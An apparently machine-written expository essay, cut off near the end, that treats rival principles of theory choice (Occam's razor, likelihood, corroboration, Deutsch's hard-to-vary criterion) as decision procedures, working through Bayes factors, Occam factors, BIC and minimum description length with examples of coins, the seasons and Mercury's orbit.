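# Choosing between rival explanations by explicit rule: simplicity, likelihood, corroboration and the hard-to-vary criterion as decision procedures

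## From a principle of preference to a procedure

Theory choice is the problem of deciding which of several competing explanations to prefer when all account for the same facts. The best-known rule, Occam's razor, favours the simpler explanation. Other rules favour the explanation that makes the evidence more probable, the one that has survived harder tests, or the one whose details nobody can change without spoiling it. Two careful people can follow the same rule and still disagree, because someone has to judge what counts as simple, as a hard test or as spoiling. In 1921 the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys tried to remove this judgement from one family of cases. They proposed giving every equation a probability in advance, with higher probabilities for simpler equations, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham’s razor* recounts. Attempts to turn the other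 principles into calculations followed.

In what follows, an explanation is a statement of what exists and how it behaves that accounts for something observed, called its explicandum. A prediction can be correct without explaining anything. In *The Reach of Explanations*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) gives the example of a conjuring trick. Anyone who has seen the show can predict that the person sawn in half will reappear unharmed, without knowing how the trick is done. Rivals are explanations of the same explicandum that cannot all be true, and a variant is an explanation with some detail changed.

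### Why the evidence does not choose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it is consistent with one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle what to believe.

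Looking into the bag would settle the matter in that case, but no finite number of data points can single out one curve. Infinitely many mathematical functions pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them while leaving infinitely many others.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed a different difficulty in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as those about instruments, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same repair for Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory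 of gravity later explained the orbit.

There are also theories that no observation could separate. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. The philosopher André Kukla gave a recipe for producing such a rival to any theory T. The rival is the claim that everything observable happens as T predicts but T is false.

Many philosophers think that this proves little. Philip Kitcher replies, in effect, that a merely possible rival needs no discussion until someone produces it. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that two theories with identical observable consequences can still differ in support, because one may follow from a broader theory that has evidence of its own. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, dismisses the general thesis as speculation resting on an impoverished account of induction. These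 are good objections to the idea that scientists choose theories for merely social reasons, but they do not remove the need for a rule. If a better account of induction picks out one theory where consistency with the data leaves many, we are using that account to choose, and we can ask for it to be written out.

### Four principles of preference

Occam's razor is named after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The familiar slogan about not multiplying entities appears nowhere in his texts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*. Ockham's own razor gave a reason not to posit a thing, but never a reason to deny that it exists. Modern philosophers have made the razor a rule for choosing the theory that, other things being equal, commits its holder to fewer kinds of thing. Sometimes,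 though, they mean the theory with fewer or more concise basic principles, and the two readings often conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives the example of Neptune, where positing one more planet saved astronomers from having to complicate the laws of motion.

Choosing by likelihood means choosing the explanation under which the evidence was more probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this probability "accuracy" and treat it as one of several virtues an explanation can have. They were prompted by a practical case of underdetermination in machine learning, in which two research groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same neural network performs the same task.

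Karl Popper thought it was a mistake even to ask how probable a hypothesis is. Instead, he wrote, "we should try to assess what tests, what trials, it has withstood", an assessment he called corroboration. In the passages reprinted as *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), he explains that testers find the most important tests by deducing predictions from the new theory and selecting those that the current theory does not imply, especially those that the current theory contradicts.

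Deutsch's principle is that a good explanation is hard to vary "while still accounting for what it purports ...".

### What a procedure needs

A decision procedure is a rule that takes stated inputs and returns a preference, a ranking or a tie in a finite number of steps, without any use of judgement along the way. In the example of the shopper's bag, the rule might be to prefer the bag with the fewest pieces of fruit. Each explanation is a pair of whole numbers, one for oranges and one for apples, and the rivals are the four pairs that cost $10. Four additions give the totals to compare. Four oranges and two apples come first with six pieces, and one orange and eight apples come last with nine. The rule meets every requirement of a decision procedure, but its ranking is useless for finding out what is in the bag.

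With explanations more interesting than fruit, every one of these parts costs some effort:

- A way of writing explanations down. A rule that counts symbols or entities has nothing to count until someone has fixed a notation, and a different notation may give a different count.
- A list of rivals. Deutsch (2016), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, holds that scientific method starts only after someone has conjectured an explanation and does not include any instructions for conjecturing. In Deutsch's view there are seldom as many as two good explanations of anything, and more typically there is one or none. A procedure must therefore either take its list from people or generate candidates mechanically, which brings in Kukla's twins and infinitely many curves.
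- A rule of comparison, stated so that two people who apply it to the same inputs get the same answer.
- A form of output. A score gives each explanation a number, and so ranks everything against everything. A verdict only sorts explanations, into refuted and unrefuted for example. A partial ordering ranks some pairs and is silent on others. If one theory posits everything that another does and something more, the other is plainly the more parsimonious, but usually each theory posits something that its rival lacks, and then the comparison gives no answer. Deutsch likewise treats "better" as a partial ordering.
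- A guarantee of stopping. Checking infinitely many candidates one at a time never ends, so the list has to be finite or there has to be a proof that the unexamined candidates cannot win.

### Preferring a theory and believing it

Occam's razor can mean that the simpler theory is more reasonable to believe, or that it is more reasonable to adopt as a working theory, whatever its chances of being true. The two are easy to confuse, but a procedure for choosing a working theory need not determine which theory to believe.

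Popper wanted only a way to choose which theory to work with. In *The Problem of Induction*, Popper (1953) argues that no number of observations can establish a law, or even make it probable, while a single accepted counterexample refutes it. This is enough to prefer one theory to another. Some counterexamples to Kepler's theory do not refute Newton's, and some counterexamples to Newton's do not refute Einstein's, so one can prefer Einstein's theory and add that it may be false. Deutsch goes further and drops belief from the account altogether. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, and Deutsch presumes that both are false. Physicists rightly go on using both because no single rival explains as much, so that probability does not measure the theories' worth.

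Anyone who does want probabilities gets them from Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H after considering the evidence. The divisor P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis on the list, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

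In a simple version of the shopper example, only two bags are possible. The apple bag holds one orange and eight apples, and the orange bag holds four oranges and two apples. This shopper usually buys mostly apples, so the apple bag gets a prior of 3/4 and the orange bag 1/4. Someone reaches in without looking and pulls out an orange. The likelihood of that is 1/9 for the apple bag and 2/3 for the orange bag. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 1/12 for the apple bag and 1/6 for the orange bag, which add up to 1/4. Dividing by that sum gives posteriors of 1/3 and 2/3, so the orange bag is now more probable.

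If we change the priors to 9/10 for the apple bag and 1/10 for the orange bag, drawing the same orange leaves the apple bag more probable, at 0.6 against 0.4. Likelihood still favours the orange bag, because the orange is six times as probable under it. The preference by posterior has reversed only because we changed the priors, which are set before the draw.

If the shopper might have bought two oranges and six apples after all, the divisor changes and every posterior above is wrong. The ratio between the posteriors of the apple bag and the orange bag is still right, because the divisor cancels, leaving the ratio of likelihoods times the ratio of priors. So we can compare two rivals without a complete list of explanations, but we need the complete list to give either one a probability. Scientists never have that list, which is a solid reason to keep preference separate from belief, even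 for someone with no sympathy for Popper.

### The seasons as a test case

Deutsch's standard example compares a Greek myth about the seasons with the astronomical explanation. In the myth, Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of agriculture, negotiates her release, on terms that include marriage to Hades and a magic seed that compels Persephone to visit him every year. During each visit Demeter is sad and commands the world to turn cold, which causes winter. In the astronomical explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.5° relative to its orbit. For half the year the northern hemisphere tilts towards the Sun and receives its rays more directly, so each patch of ground gets more heat, while the southern hemisphere tilts away. Six months later the positions are reversed.

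Both explanations predict one winter a year in Greece, but they make different predictions for Australia. If Demeter's sadness chills the world, winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia should be cold in January. If the tilt is the cause, Australia should be warm then, and it is. The summer solstice there falls around 21 December, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Solstices, equinoxes and the seasons*. The same observation rules out the idea that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun, since both hemispheres would then share their seasons, as the Perimeter Institute's *PI kids are asking* explains.

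Even this tidy case depends on how the explanation is written down. Tales of Times Forgotten's *Persephone Is in the Underworld During the Summer, Not the Winter* (2023) defends a reading, shared by some other scholars, in which Persephone is absent in summer, so the myth makes a different prediction for Greece. The version used here is the winter one, which Deutsch tells and most people know.

Had the Greeks learned that Australia's seasons are opposite to theirs, Deutsch points out, they could have said that Demeter in her sadness banishes warmth from her vicinity, and that it has to go somewhere, namely south. The repaired myth fits both places. Popper's rule against ad hoc additions, those made only to save a theory from an awkward observation, does not exclude this repair. In the account given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the rule excludes untestable additions,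 and this one can be tested by sailing south. No such easy change would have rescued the tilt theory if the hemispheres had turned out to share their seasons.

A rule of preference can therefore be applied to the explanations of the seasons in three cases: with evidence from Greece alone, with evidence from Australia added, and with the myth repaired to fit that evidence. The observations favour one explanation over the other only in the second case. Deutsch thinks the tilt theory is better in all three, and that the Greeks should have been dissatisfied with the myth even without observations from the south.

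Two further theories are useful tests because each exposes a weakness in a rule. The first, a catch-all, is that the gods make whatever weather they please. No observation can contradict it, so a rule that only counts failed predictions will never penalize it. It is also very short. Deutsch objects that a theory that could explain anything explains nothing, and a sound procedure should rank the catch-all below the tilt theory.

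The other probe is the tilt theory with an idle claim attached, for instance that the sun god enjoys the view. It makes the same predictions as the plain tilt theory and so has the same likelihood. John Stuart Mill held that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B when A suffices. This supports leaving B out, but not the stronger step of preferring "A and not B", which here means denying that the sun god enjoys the view. The plain and padded theories can both be true, so by the definition above they are variants, not rivals, and a procedure that compares only rivals does not apply to them. A procedure that ranks by probability will never put the padded theory ahead, since A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. It gets the right answer for a reason unrelated to explanation, because the same arithmetic favours any theory that claims less.

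| Explanation | Greece in January | Australia in January |
|---|---|---|
| Persephone myth | cold | cold |
| Repaired myth | cold | warm |
| Axis tilt | cold | warm |
| Axis tilt plus the sun god's pleasure | cold | warm |
| Catch-all | anything | anything |
| Observed | cold | warm |

### Judging a formal version

The most basic requirement for a formal version of a principle is that someone can carry it out. An exact definition may still provide no way to compute the quantity it defines, or it may require an input that nobody has, such as a list of every possible theory.

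A procedure should also agree with its principle where the principle's answer is clear, even if that answer is wrong. Deutsch rejects Occam's razor because "Demeter did it" is a very simple explanation of the seasons but an easy one to vary. A formal simplicity rule that ranked it above the tilt theory might therefore be faithful to the razor, and the fault would lie with the razor. A formal version of the hard-to-vary criterion that gave the same ranking would itself be at fault, because the criterion clearly favors the tilt theory.

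The calculation also needs inputs that the principle does not specify. Bayes' theorem needs priors, and in the fruit example the priors decided the result. Simplicity needs a measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three: the number of entities posited, the length of the description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They warn that different measures may rank the same explanations differently. Whoever picks the measure has therefore made part of the choice between the theories before the procedure starts.

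## Likelihood and the built-in penalty for flexible theories

Likelihood can be used to choose between hypotheses without priors. The law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965, holds that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly. Drawing an orange from the shopper's bag favours the orange bag by six to one, whatever the shopper usually buys.

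Hacking added that we should reject a hypothesis if and only if some rival has much better support. The statistician George Barnard, himself a defender of likelihood, objected that this rule would reject every hypothesis. In *The Logic of Statistical Inference*, a review of Hacking's book, Barnard (1972) pointed out that there is always such a rival, namely "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

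*BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) illustrates the objection with a coin. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and writes down the sequence. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of ten a probability of 1/1024. Under the rival hypothesis, the probability of heads was 1 on exactly those tosses that landed heads and 0 on the others. Its likelihood is 1, so the likelihood ratio favors it over the fair coin by 1,024 to one, and after twenty tosses the ratio would be about a million to one. Such a rival exists for every possible sequence, so the rule rejects the fair-coin hypothesis even when it is true.

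A likelihood of 1 is not suspicious in itself. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, describe how compilers of mathematical tables caught plagiarists. In a table of 1,000 sines, about 100 entries could be rounded either up or down, and the compiler rounded them at random. The same pattern of roundings in a competitor's table has a probability of 1 if the competitor copied and 1/2¹⁰⁰ if the competitor calculated independently. This ratio is convincing evidence of copying because the compiler's table fixed the pattern before anyone looked at the competitor's. The hypothesis that a coin was fated to land as it did also has a likelihood of 1, but only because someone wrote it after seeing the tosses. The law of likelihood doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a likelihood doesn't depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis.

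Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, defends the law by arguing that it applies only within a statistical model, which is a family of hypotheses that differ in the value of some parameter. The usual model of a coin has one unknown probability of heads, the same for every toss. The fated coin has a different probability on each toss, so it does not belong to that family. Lew says that anyone who wants to compare the two models has to weight them with priors, and would surely give the fated coin a very low one. This answers the objection but makes the law much less useful as a decision procedure, because rival explanations usually come from different families.

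Comparing hypotheses within one family doesn't remove the preference for flexibility either. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.7, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1/450. That is about 2.3 times the probability under a fair coin. Unless the tosses split exactly evenly, some biased coin fits better than the fair one.

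### Averaging instead of fitting

The remedy is to stop giving a flexible theory credit for its best fit alone. If a theory M has an adjustable parameter θ, its marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over all the values that θ could have taken:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

D is the data, and the prior p(θ | M) is how plausible each value of the parameter θ was before the data came in. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. A theory with no adjustable parameters needs no averaging, so its marginal likelihood is its likelihood.

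The average penalises flexible theories even though it contains no explicit term for complexity. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) explains that this happens because the probabilities a theory gives to all possible data sets must add up to one. A theory that could accommodate many results has to divide its probability among them, which leaves less for the result that occurs.

One theory is that a coin is fair. The other is that it has some unknown bias, with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible beforehand. If the probability of heads is p, a particular sequence with seven heads and three tails has a probability of p⁷(1 − p)³. This is 1/450 at p = 0.7, about 1/2,100 at 0.9, and about 1/150,000 at 0.2. The average over all values of p is 7! × 3! / 11!, or 1/1320. If the coin is fair, the probability is 1/1024, which is 1.29 times as high.

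We can now split the marginal likelihood of the unknown bias into two parts:

marginal likelihood = best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The Occam factor is a theory's average likelihood divided by its best-fit likelihood. Here it is 450/1320, or 0.34. The adjustable theory's best-fit likelihood is 2.28 times the fair coin's, but multiplying by the Occam factor reduces its score to 0.78 of the fair coin's.

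MacKay approximates the Occam factor as the width of the range of parameter values that remain plausible after the data, divided by the width of the range that was plausible before. Ten tosses leave roughly a third of the original range plausible. The factor heavily penalizes a theory that has to be finely tuned, meaning that only a small part of its original range agrees with the data.

Twenty tosses with fourteen heads show the same proportion of heads, but the verdict reverses:

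| | 7 heads in 10 | 14 heads in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/1,024 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Unknown bias, best fit (0.7) | 1/450 | about 1/202,000 |
| Occam factor | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Unknown bias, averaged | 1/1,320 | 1/813,960 |
| Bayes factor | 1.29 for fair | 1.29 for unknown bias |

Doubling the number of tosses squares the advantage in fit, from 2.28 to 5.18, but shrinks the Occam factor only from 0.34 to 0.25. Multiplying 5.18 by 0.25 gives 1.29, which is very weak evidence for a bias. If the proportion stays at 70%, the gain in fit grows exponentially with the number of tosses, while the penalty grows only as the square root of that number. The penalty therefore delays acceptance of a real bias but does not prevent it. Taking logarithms of these figures turns them into description lengths in bits.

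Averaging also deals with the fated coin. Before the tosses, the believer in fate can say only that one of the 1,024 possible sequences has to happen. If we treat the fated sequence as a parameter and all its values as equally plausible, one value gives the data a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, so the average is 1/1024. The fated coin's Occam factor cancels its advantage in fit, and it ties with the fair coin.

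When two theories with equal priors fit the data equally well, the Occam factors decide between them. MacKay takes the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which can be generated by the rule "add 4" or by a cubic formula with fractional coefficients that predicts −19.9 and 1043.8 as the next two numbers. He assumes that the first number and the amount added could each have been any whole number from −50 to 50, and gives the fractions in the cubic a similar range. The marginal likelihood is then about 1 in 10,000 for the theory that the numbers rise by a constant amount and 2.5 in a trillion for the cubic theory, which makes the first theory about forty million times as probable. In the standard approximation, each added parameter contributes another factor, and *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) notes that the penalty therefore grows exponentially with the number of extra parameters.

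The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a theory's flexibility. Two theories with one parameter each will have different Occam factors if one allows its parameter a wider range, and some formulas with very few parameters can fit any data.

The same arithmetic can count against extra entities. MacKay describes a picture of a tree with part of a box visible on each side of the trunk, and the two parts match in height and colour. There could be one box behind the tree or two. Two boxes could each have any of about 20 distinguishable heights and 16 colours, so the probability that they match in both is 1/320. After also accounting for the coincidence that the trunk would have to hide an edge of each box, MacKay finds that the picture favours one box by about a thousand to one.

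### Mercury's orbit

Jefferys and Berger applied the method to Mercury's orbit, which Newton's mechanics could not fully explain. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by 5,599 arc-seconds per century (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree), and known causes leave about 43 of these unexplained. To explain the remainder, astronomers proposed the planet Vulcan, rings of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, and an exponent in the law of gravitation slightly different from 2. Each proposal had a quantity that its supporters could adjust to fit the orbit. Jefferys and Berger treat the proposals together as a "fudged Newtonian" theory and compare it with general relativity, which has nothing to adjust.

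Jefferys and Berger take their data from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity. Poor gave the unexplained shift in Mercury's perihelion as 41.6 ± 1.4 arc-seconds per century. Jefferys and Berger take the 1.4 to be a "probable error", the convention of the time, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.0. According to Poor, general relativity predicted 42.9. Because the shift is measured on a continuous scale, the likelihood is a probability density rather than a probability. A bell curve centred on 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0 has a density of 0.16 at 41.6.

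Jefferys and Berger centre the Newtonian theory's prior for the size of the shift on zero, because Newton's theory had succeeded so well that small departures from it were more credible than large ones. They make the prior symmetrical because the shift could have gone either way. They set its standard deviation at 50 arc-seconds because an effect that moved Mercury's orbit by 100 arc-seconds would also have noticeably disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars. After they add the measurement error, the density at 41.6 is 0.0056, and the Bayes factor is 28.6 in favour of Einstein.

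Fit alone would have favored the Newtonian theory. If it is adjusted to produce exactly 41.6, it gives a density of 0.20, which is 1.24 times the density under relativity. The Occam factor of about 1/35 reverses this, because the Newtonian theory could have been adjusted just as easily to fit a shift of −60 or +15.

### The width of the prior

Jefferys and Berger admit that the choice of 50 arc-seconds "seems rather arbitrary", so they try every other width. The Bayes factor in favour of relativity never falls below 27.76. They then drop the bell curve and allow any prior that is symmetrical about zero and declines on either side, and the evidence still favours relativity by at least 15 to one. This is a good way to handle an unknown input, because the conclusion holds for a whole class of priors.

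But the guarantee is only a lower limit. The Bayes factor would be about 200 with a prior standard deviation of 500 and about 2,000 with one of 5,000, and it grows without limit as the prior widens. Anyone can therefore make a flexible theory look arbitrarily bad by giving its parameter a wide enough range. MacKay warns that model comparison is meaningless with an improper prior, one spread so widely that it does not add up to one.

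The opposite abuse is to make the prior too narrow. A Newtonian who reads Poor's figure and then announces that the theory had always implied 41.6 has no range of values to average over, and wins by a factor of 1.24. Jefferys and Berger exclude this by insisting that we think about the predictions before seeing the data. That is sound advice for the person using the formula, but the formula works the same whenever the prior was written.

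The coin comparison also depends on the range allowed for p. If the rival to the fair coin is a coin biased towards heads by an unknown amount, p ranges only from 0.5 to 1. The rival's marginal likelihood for seven heads in ten then rises to about 1/744. The fair coin, previously ahead by a factor of 1.29, now trails by a factor of 1.38, although the tosses and the number of parameters are unchanged.

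Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, shows that the right width for a prior depends on what the parameter represents, which can't be determined from the equation alone. The example is a falling object whose distance fallen follows either a quadratic law or a cubic one with an extra term for changing acceleration. With a prior of width 50 m/s³ on the extra term, four measurements favour the quadratic law by a Bayes factor of about 120. If the term represents a possible drift in the strength of gravity, which we already know must be tiny, a width far below 1 m/s³ is reasonable, and the Bayes factor is then close to 1, favouring neither law. If the object is a fluttering sheet of paper, a wide prior makes sense.

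### Leaving the prior out

Computing the average can be hard when there are many parameters, and stating a prior for each is a nuisance. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, avoids both:

BIC = P ln N − 2 ln L

P is the number of adjustable parameters, N is the number of data points and L is the best-fit likelihood. The rule is to choose the theory with the lower BIC. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by approximating the marginal likelihood around its peak and keeping only the terms that dominate when N is large. The prior drops out because its contribution stays the same size while the other terms grow with N.

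For seven heads in ten tosses, BIC is 13.9 for the fair coin and 14.5 for the unknown bias, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.39 for the fair coin (the exact figure was 1.29). For fourteen heads in twenty, BIC gives a Bayes factor of 1.16 for the unknown bias. In both cases it favours the same hypothesis as the exact calculation, even with so few tosses.

BIC fails in the Mercury case. If Poor's figure counts as a single data point, ln N is zero, the penalty vanishes and the fudged Newtonian theory wins. It would be unfair to blame BIC, which is an approximation for large samples. But the case shows that BIC replaces the choice of a prior with a choice about how to count observations. Someone has to decide whether a figure that summarises many years of astronomy is one observation or thousands.

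### The list of rivals and the prior odds

We can compute a Bayes factor without a complete list of rivals, and the 28.6 for relativity would be just as large if both theories were false. To turn it into a probability for relativity, we would need the likelihood of Poor's figure if relativity is false. Titelbaum (2024) makes this explicit by writing Bayes' theorem with a prior and a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis "not H". The prior is simply one minus the prior of H. But "relativity is false" does not give any particular probability to a shift of 41.6 until someone lists the ways it could be false and weights them.

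Barnard thought this undermined the Bayesian's claim to have an absolute scale. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard's 101st Birthday* (2016), he imagines calculating a probability of one third that a penny is unbiased, and objects that such a figure is conditional "on your having thought of a certain set of alternatives". It cannot be compared with a figure for another penny calculated from a different set of alternatives. MacKay accepts the limitation and leaves the divisor out of Bayes' theorem when ranking models, because researchers often invent new models after the data arrive.

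As with the bags, we still have to multiply the Bayes factor by the prior odds, the ratio of the priors. An astronomer who in 1921 considered some Newtonian repair a hundred times as probable as relativity should still have preferred the repair by 3.5 to one after seeing Mercury's orbit. Jefferys and Berger suggest that the Bayes factor may settle the question without the prior odds. That is true of the plagiarised table, where no reasonable prior odds could outweigh 2¹⁰⁰, but a factor of 28.6 is too small to persuade a convinced Newtonian.

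### How automatic the razor is

Wrinch and Jeffreys had built a preference for simplicity into the priors. Around 1980 E. T. Jaynes, and independently the statisticians Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter, noticed that averaging the likelihood over a theory's parameter values produces such a preference even when the priors don't favour the simpler theory. Smith and Spiegelhalter called the Bayes factor a "fully automatic Occam's Razor". Jefferys and Berger replied that it is not fully automatic, because someone still has to model how the complex law affects the data.

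Fowlie's paper defends the automatic razor in a current dispute in particle physics. The mass of the Z boson, a particle that carries the weak force, is about 100 GeV, but in some theories quantum effects contribute roughly 10¹⁸ GeV, and another parameter has to cancel nearly all of it. Many physicists find such fine-tuning incredible and call theories that need it unnatural. Fowlie compares a simple theory that needs the cancellation with one that doesn't. The adjustable parameter has the same prior in both, with every order of magnitude equally plausible. The Bayes factor against the fine-tuned theory is about 10³². This is the Occam factor again, since only a tiny part of the parameter's range gives the observed mass.

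Wells (2025) argues in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* that the improbability means something only if the parameters were drawn at random from many possibilities. Sabine Hossenfelder, another critic of naturalness, objects that a probability distribution over parameter values is extra structure, which Occam's razor ought to remove. Fowlie answers both that the probabilities describe our uncertainty about the parameters, not how their values arose, so they require no randomness and add nothing to the theory. This seems right as a reply to Wells, because people routinely give probabilities to settled facts they don't know.

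It leaves open which distribution to use. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026), a partial defence of naturalness, concedes that arguments of this kind need a distribution, that physicists have not provided one, and that any they provide would introduce the arbitrariness naturalness was meant to remove. Fowlie's best response is to try other distributions. Cancelling the factor of 10³² by widening the rival theory's prior would require its parameter to range over about 10³² times as many orders of magnitude. The conclusion here holds for a wide choice of priors, as it did for Mercury. It did not for the falling object, so the razor's strength has to be established case by case.

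Fowlie also approvingly quotes the statistician Radford Neal's view that Bayesians need not worry about Occam's razor, because it will apply itself to the extent that it is valid. But the automatic penalty falls on whatever the prior makes improbable. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) makes this point about scientific simulators, where the complexity that the marginal likelihood penalises may not be the kind that matters for the task. Fowlie grants that the prior odds could in principle outweigh even 10³², and that statisticians such as Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin reject this way of comparing models.

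### Prediction without explanation

The theories of the seasons show how far likelihood agrees with our judgements about explanations. With evidence from Greece alone, the Persephone myth and the tilt theory both have a likelihood of 1. Adding evidence from Australia reduces the myth's likelihood to 0. The catch-all theory, that the gods make whatever weather they please, also does worse than the tilt theory, as we would judge it should. If the gods are equally likely to make each place warm or cold in January, the observed combination has a probability of 1/4, and each further place halves it. But the catch-all theory doesn't include the assumption that warm and cold are equally likely, so the person doing the calculation has to add it.

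The repaired myth, in which Demeter sends the warmth south, has a likelihood of 1 and ties with the tilt theory. The formula averages only over a theory's stated parameters, and the repaired myth has none. One could argue that the myth-makers might as easily have had the warmth vanish, and averaging over both versions would halve the likelihood, but the formula does not require this.

Barnard observed that on Hacking's account we judge hypotheses purely by the data and not by "any structural properties they may possess". Averaging takes account of only one such property, the spread of a theory's predictions. The fair-coin and fated-coin theories explain the tosses differently, one by chance and the other by destiny, but they give every sequence the same probability, so no number of tosses can distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a positivist view on which this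 is not a problem, because theories with the same likelihoods are essentially the same theory in different words.

An almanac is a problem for that view. Suppose its only content is that January is cold in Greece and warm in Australia. It has a likelihood of 1 and no adjustable parameters, so its marginal likelihood equals that of the tilt theory, although it explains nothing. The prior cannot favour the tilt theory either, because that theory, together with some ordinary physics, implies everything in the almanac and so has more content. The prior never favours the padded tilt theory over the plain one for the same reason.

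## Simplicity as length of description

Bayes factors do not set the prior probabilities of rival theories, and Occam's razor suggests giving the simpler theory the higher prior. Applying this rule requires a measure of simplicity that works for any theory. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed the same measure, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object, now called the object's Kolmogorov complexity.

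Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program with a loop prints it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly contains the whole string and an instruction to print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, and a program can use this imbalance to encode the string in roughly 7,200 bits. Any regularity shortens the description, so Grünwald treats learning about data and compressing them as the same activity.

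### The coin in bits

The statistician Jorma Rissanen turned this into a rule for choosing hypotheses in 1978 and named it minimum description length. In its original form, the rule is to choose the hypothesis H that gives data D the smallest total of

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. In information theory, if the hypothesis gives the data a probability P, the best code needs −log₂ P bits, so probable data get short descriptions. If the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, each toss takes one bit. If the hypothesis is that it lands heads 70% of the time, a head takes 0.51 bits and a tail 1.74, so a sequence with seven heads and three tails takes 8.81 bits instead of 10.

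The reader of the message also has to know that the bias is 0.7. Because n tosses determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, only about √n values are worth distinguishing. Picking one takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits, which is 1.66 bits for ten tosses. The biased coin then needs 10.47 bits in total. The fair coin has no bias to state and needs only 10, so it gives the shorter description.

| | 7 heads in 10 | 14 heads in 20 | 700 heads in 1,000 |
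|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin: data | 8.81 | 17.63 | 881.3 |
| Biased coin: stating the bias | 1.66 | 2.16 | 5.0 |
| Biased coin: total | 10.47 | 19.79 | 886.3 |

The verdicts agree with the Bayes factors, because any probability can be turned into a code length. The unknown bias gave seven heads in ten a marginal likelihood of 1/1320, which becomes 10.37 bits, 0.37 more than the fair coin needs. Each bit of difference is a factor of two, so the Bayes factor in favour of the fair coin is 2 to the power 0.37, or 1.29. The two-part total of 10.47 bits is slightly different because its penalty, half of log₂ n, is approximate. The Bayesian information criterion has the same penalty when written in bits, so it gives the same approximate factor of 1.39.

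Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, consider several ways of coding n data points, including the Bayesian average. For well-behaved models with k parameters, all of them need the best-fit length plus (k/2) log n, to within an amount that does not grow with n. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) points out that when the hypotheses are coded too, the total length is minus the logarithm of the product of the marginal likelihood and the prior, so the theory with the shortest description is also the most probable. Choosing a code for hypotheses therefore amounts to choosing priors. For example, a theory that takes 20 bits to state has a prior of about one in a million.

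The fated coin needs 10 bits to state its sequence and none for the data, so it ties with the fair coin again.

### A prior over all programs

A hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the two-part rule is arbitrary until someone fixes the code. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed using a general-purpose programming language and considering all programs at once. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as its program. A given program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

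M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every program p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program once and ignores longer programs that only add digits to one already counted. To predict whether the next digit is 1, we add a 1 to the end of the string and divide M of the new string by M of the original. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, but every program that agrees with the data keeps some weight.

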